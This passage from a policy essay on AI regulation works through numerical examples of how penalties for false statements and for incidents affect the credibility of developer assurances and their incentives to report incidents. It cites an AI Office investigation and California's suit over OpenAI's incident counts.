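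An open investigation is weak evidence that a developer is unsound, since officials also investigate companies that turn out to have done nothing wrong. The developer's replies to the AI Office should be more informative, because it risks a fine if they are misleading. A government buyer could ask a bidder for a copy of its replies.

### How penalties change the next assurance

Penalties for false statements can make later assurances more credible. Suppose 95 of 100 sound developers and 90 of 100 unsound ones would claim to monitor every test. If a credible penalty for lying cuts those numbers to 90 and 30, a regulator who initially thought a developer was 50% likely to be sound would raise that estimate to 75% after hearing the claim, instead of 51%.

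A harsher penalty that also punishes honest mistakes may discourage sound developers from making the claim. Suppose only 40 of 100 sound developers and 10 of 100 unsound ones still make it. The claim then raises the official's estimate that a developer is sound to 80%, but the 60 silent sound developers become harder to tell from the 90 silent unsound ones. Officials should therefore save the heaviest penalties for statements that developers knew were false or did not check.

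Penalties for incidents can also discourage reporting. Suppose a developer would be fined $20m for an incident it reports, and an incident it hides has a 25% chance of being discovered. Hiding is cheaper on average unless discovery would cost the developer more than $80m. If a regulator raises the fine for the incident itself to $50m, discovery has to cost more than $200m, or the higher fine leads to fewer reports.

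A developer can avoid even that risk by not looking for incidents. To prevent this, regulators can require adequate monitoring and penalise developers that neglect it, even if nothing goes wrong. They can also reduce the fine for incidents that a developer finds, reports promptly and fixes, without excusing any false statement it made about them.

California's suit may discourage other developers from counting incidents, because the state used OpenAI's own count of more than 80 against it. But if the state had ignored the gap between that count and the 27 incidents OpenAI had made public, developers would have learned that they could publish incomplete totals without consequence. If a court finds OpenAI liable, it could make developers less wary of counting by basing penalties on misleading statements and inadequate safeguards instead of the number of incidents the company counted.
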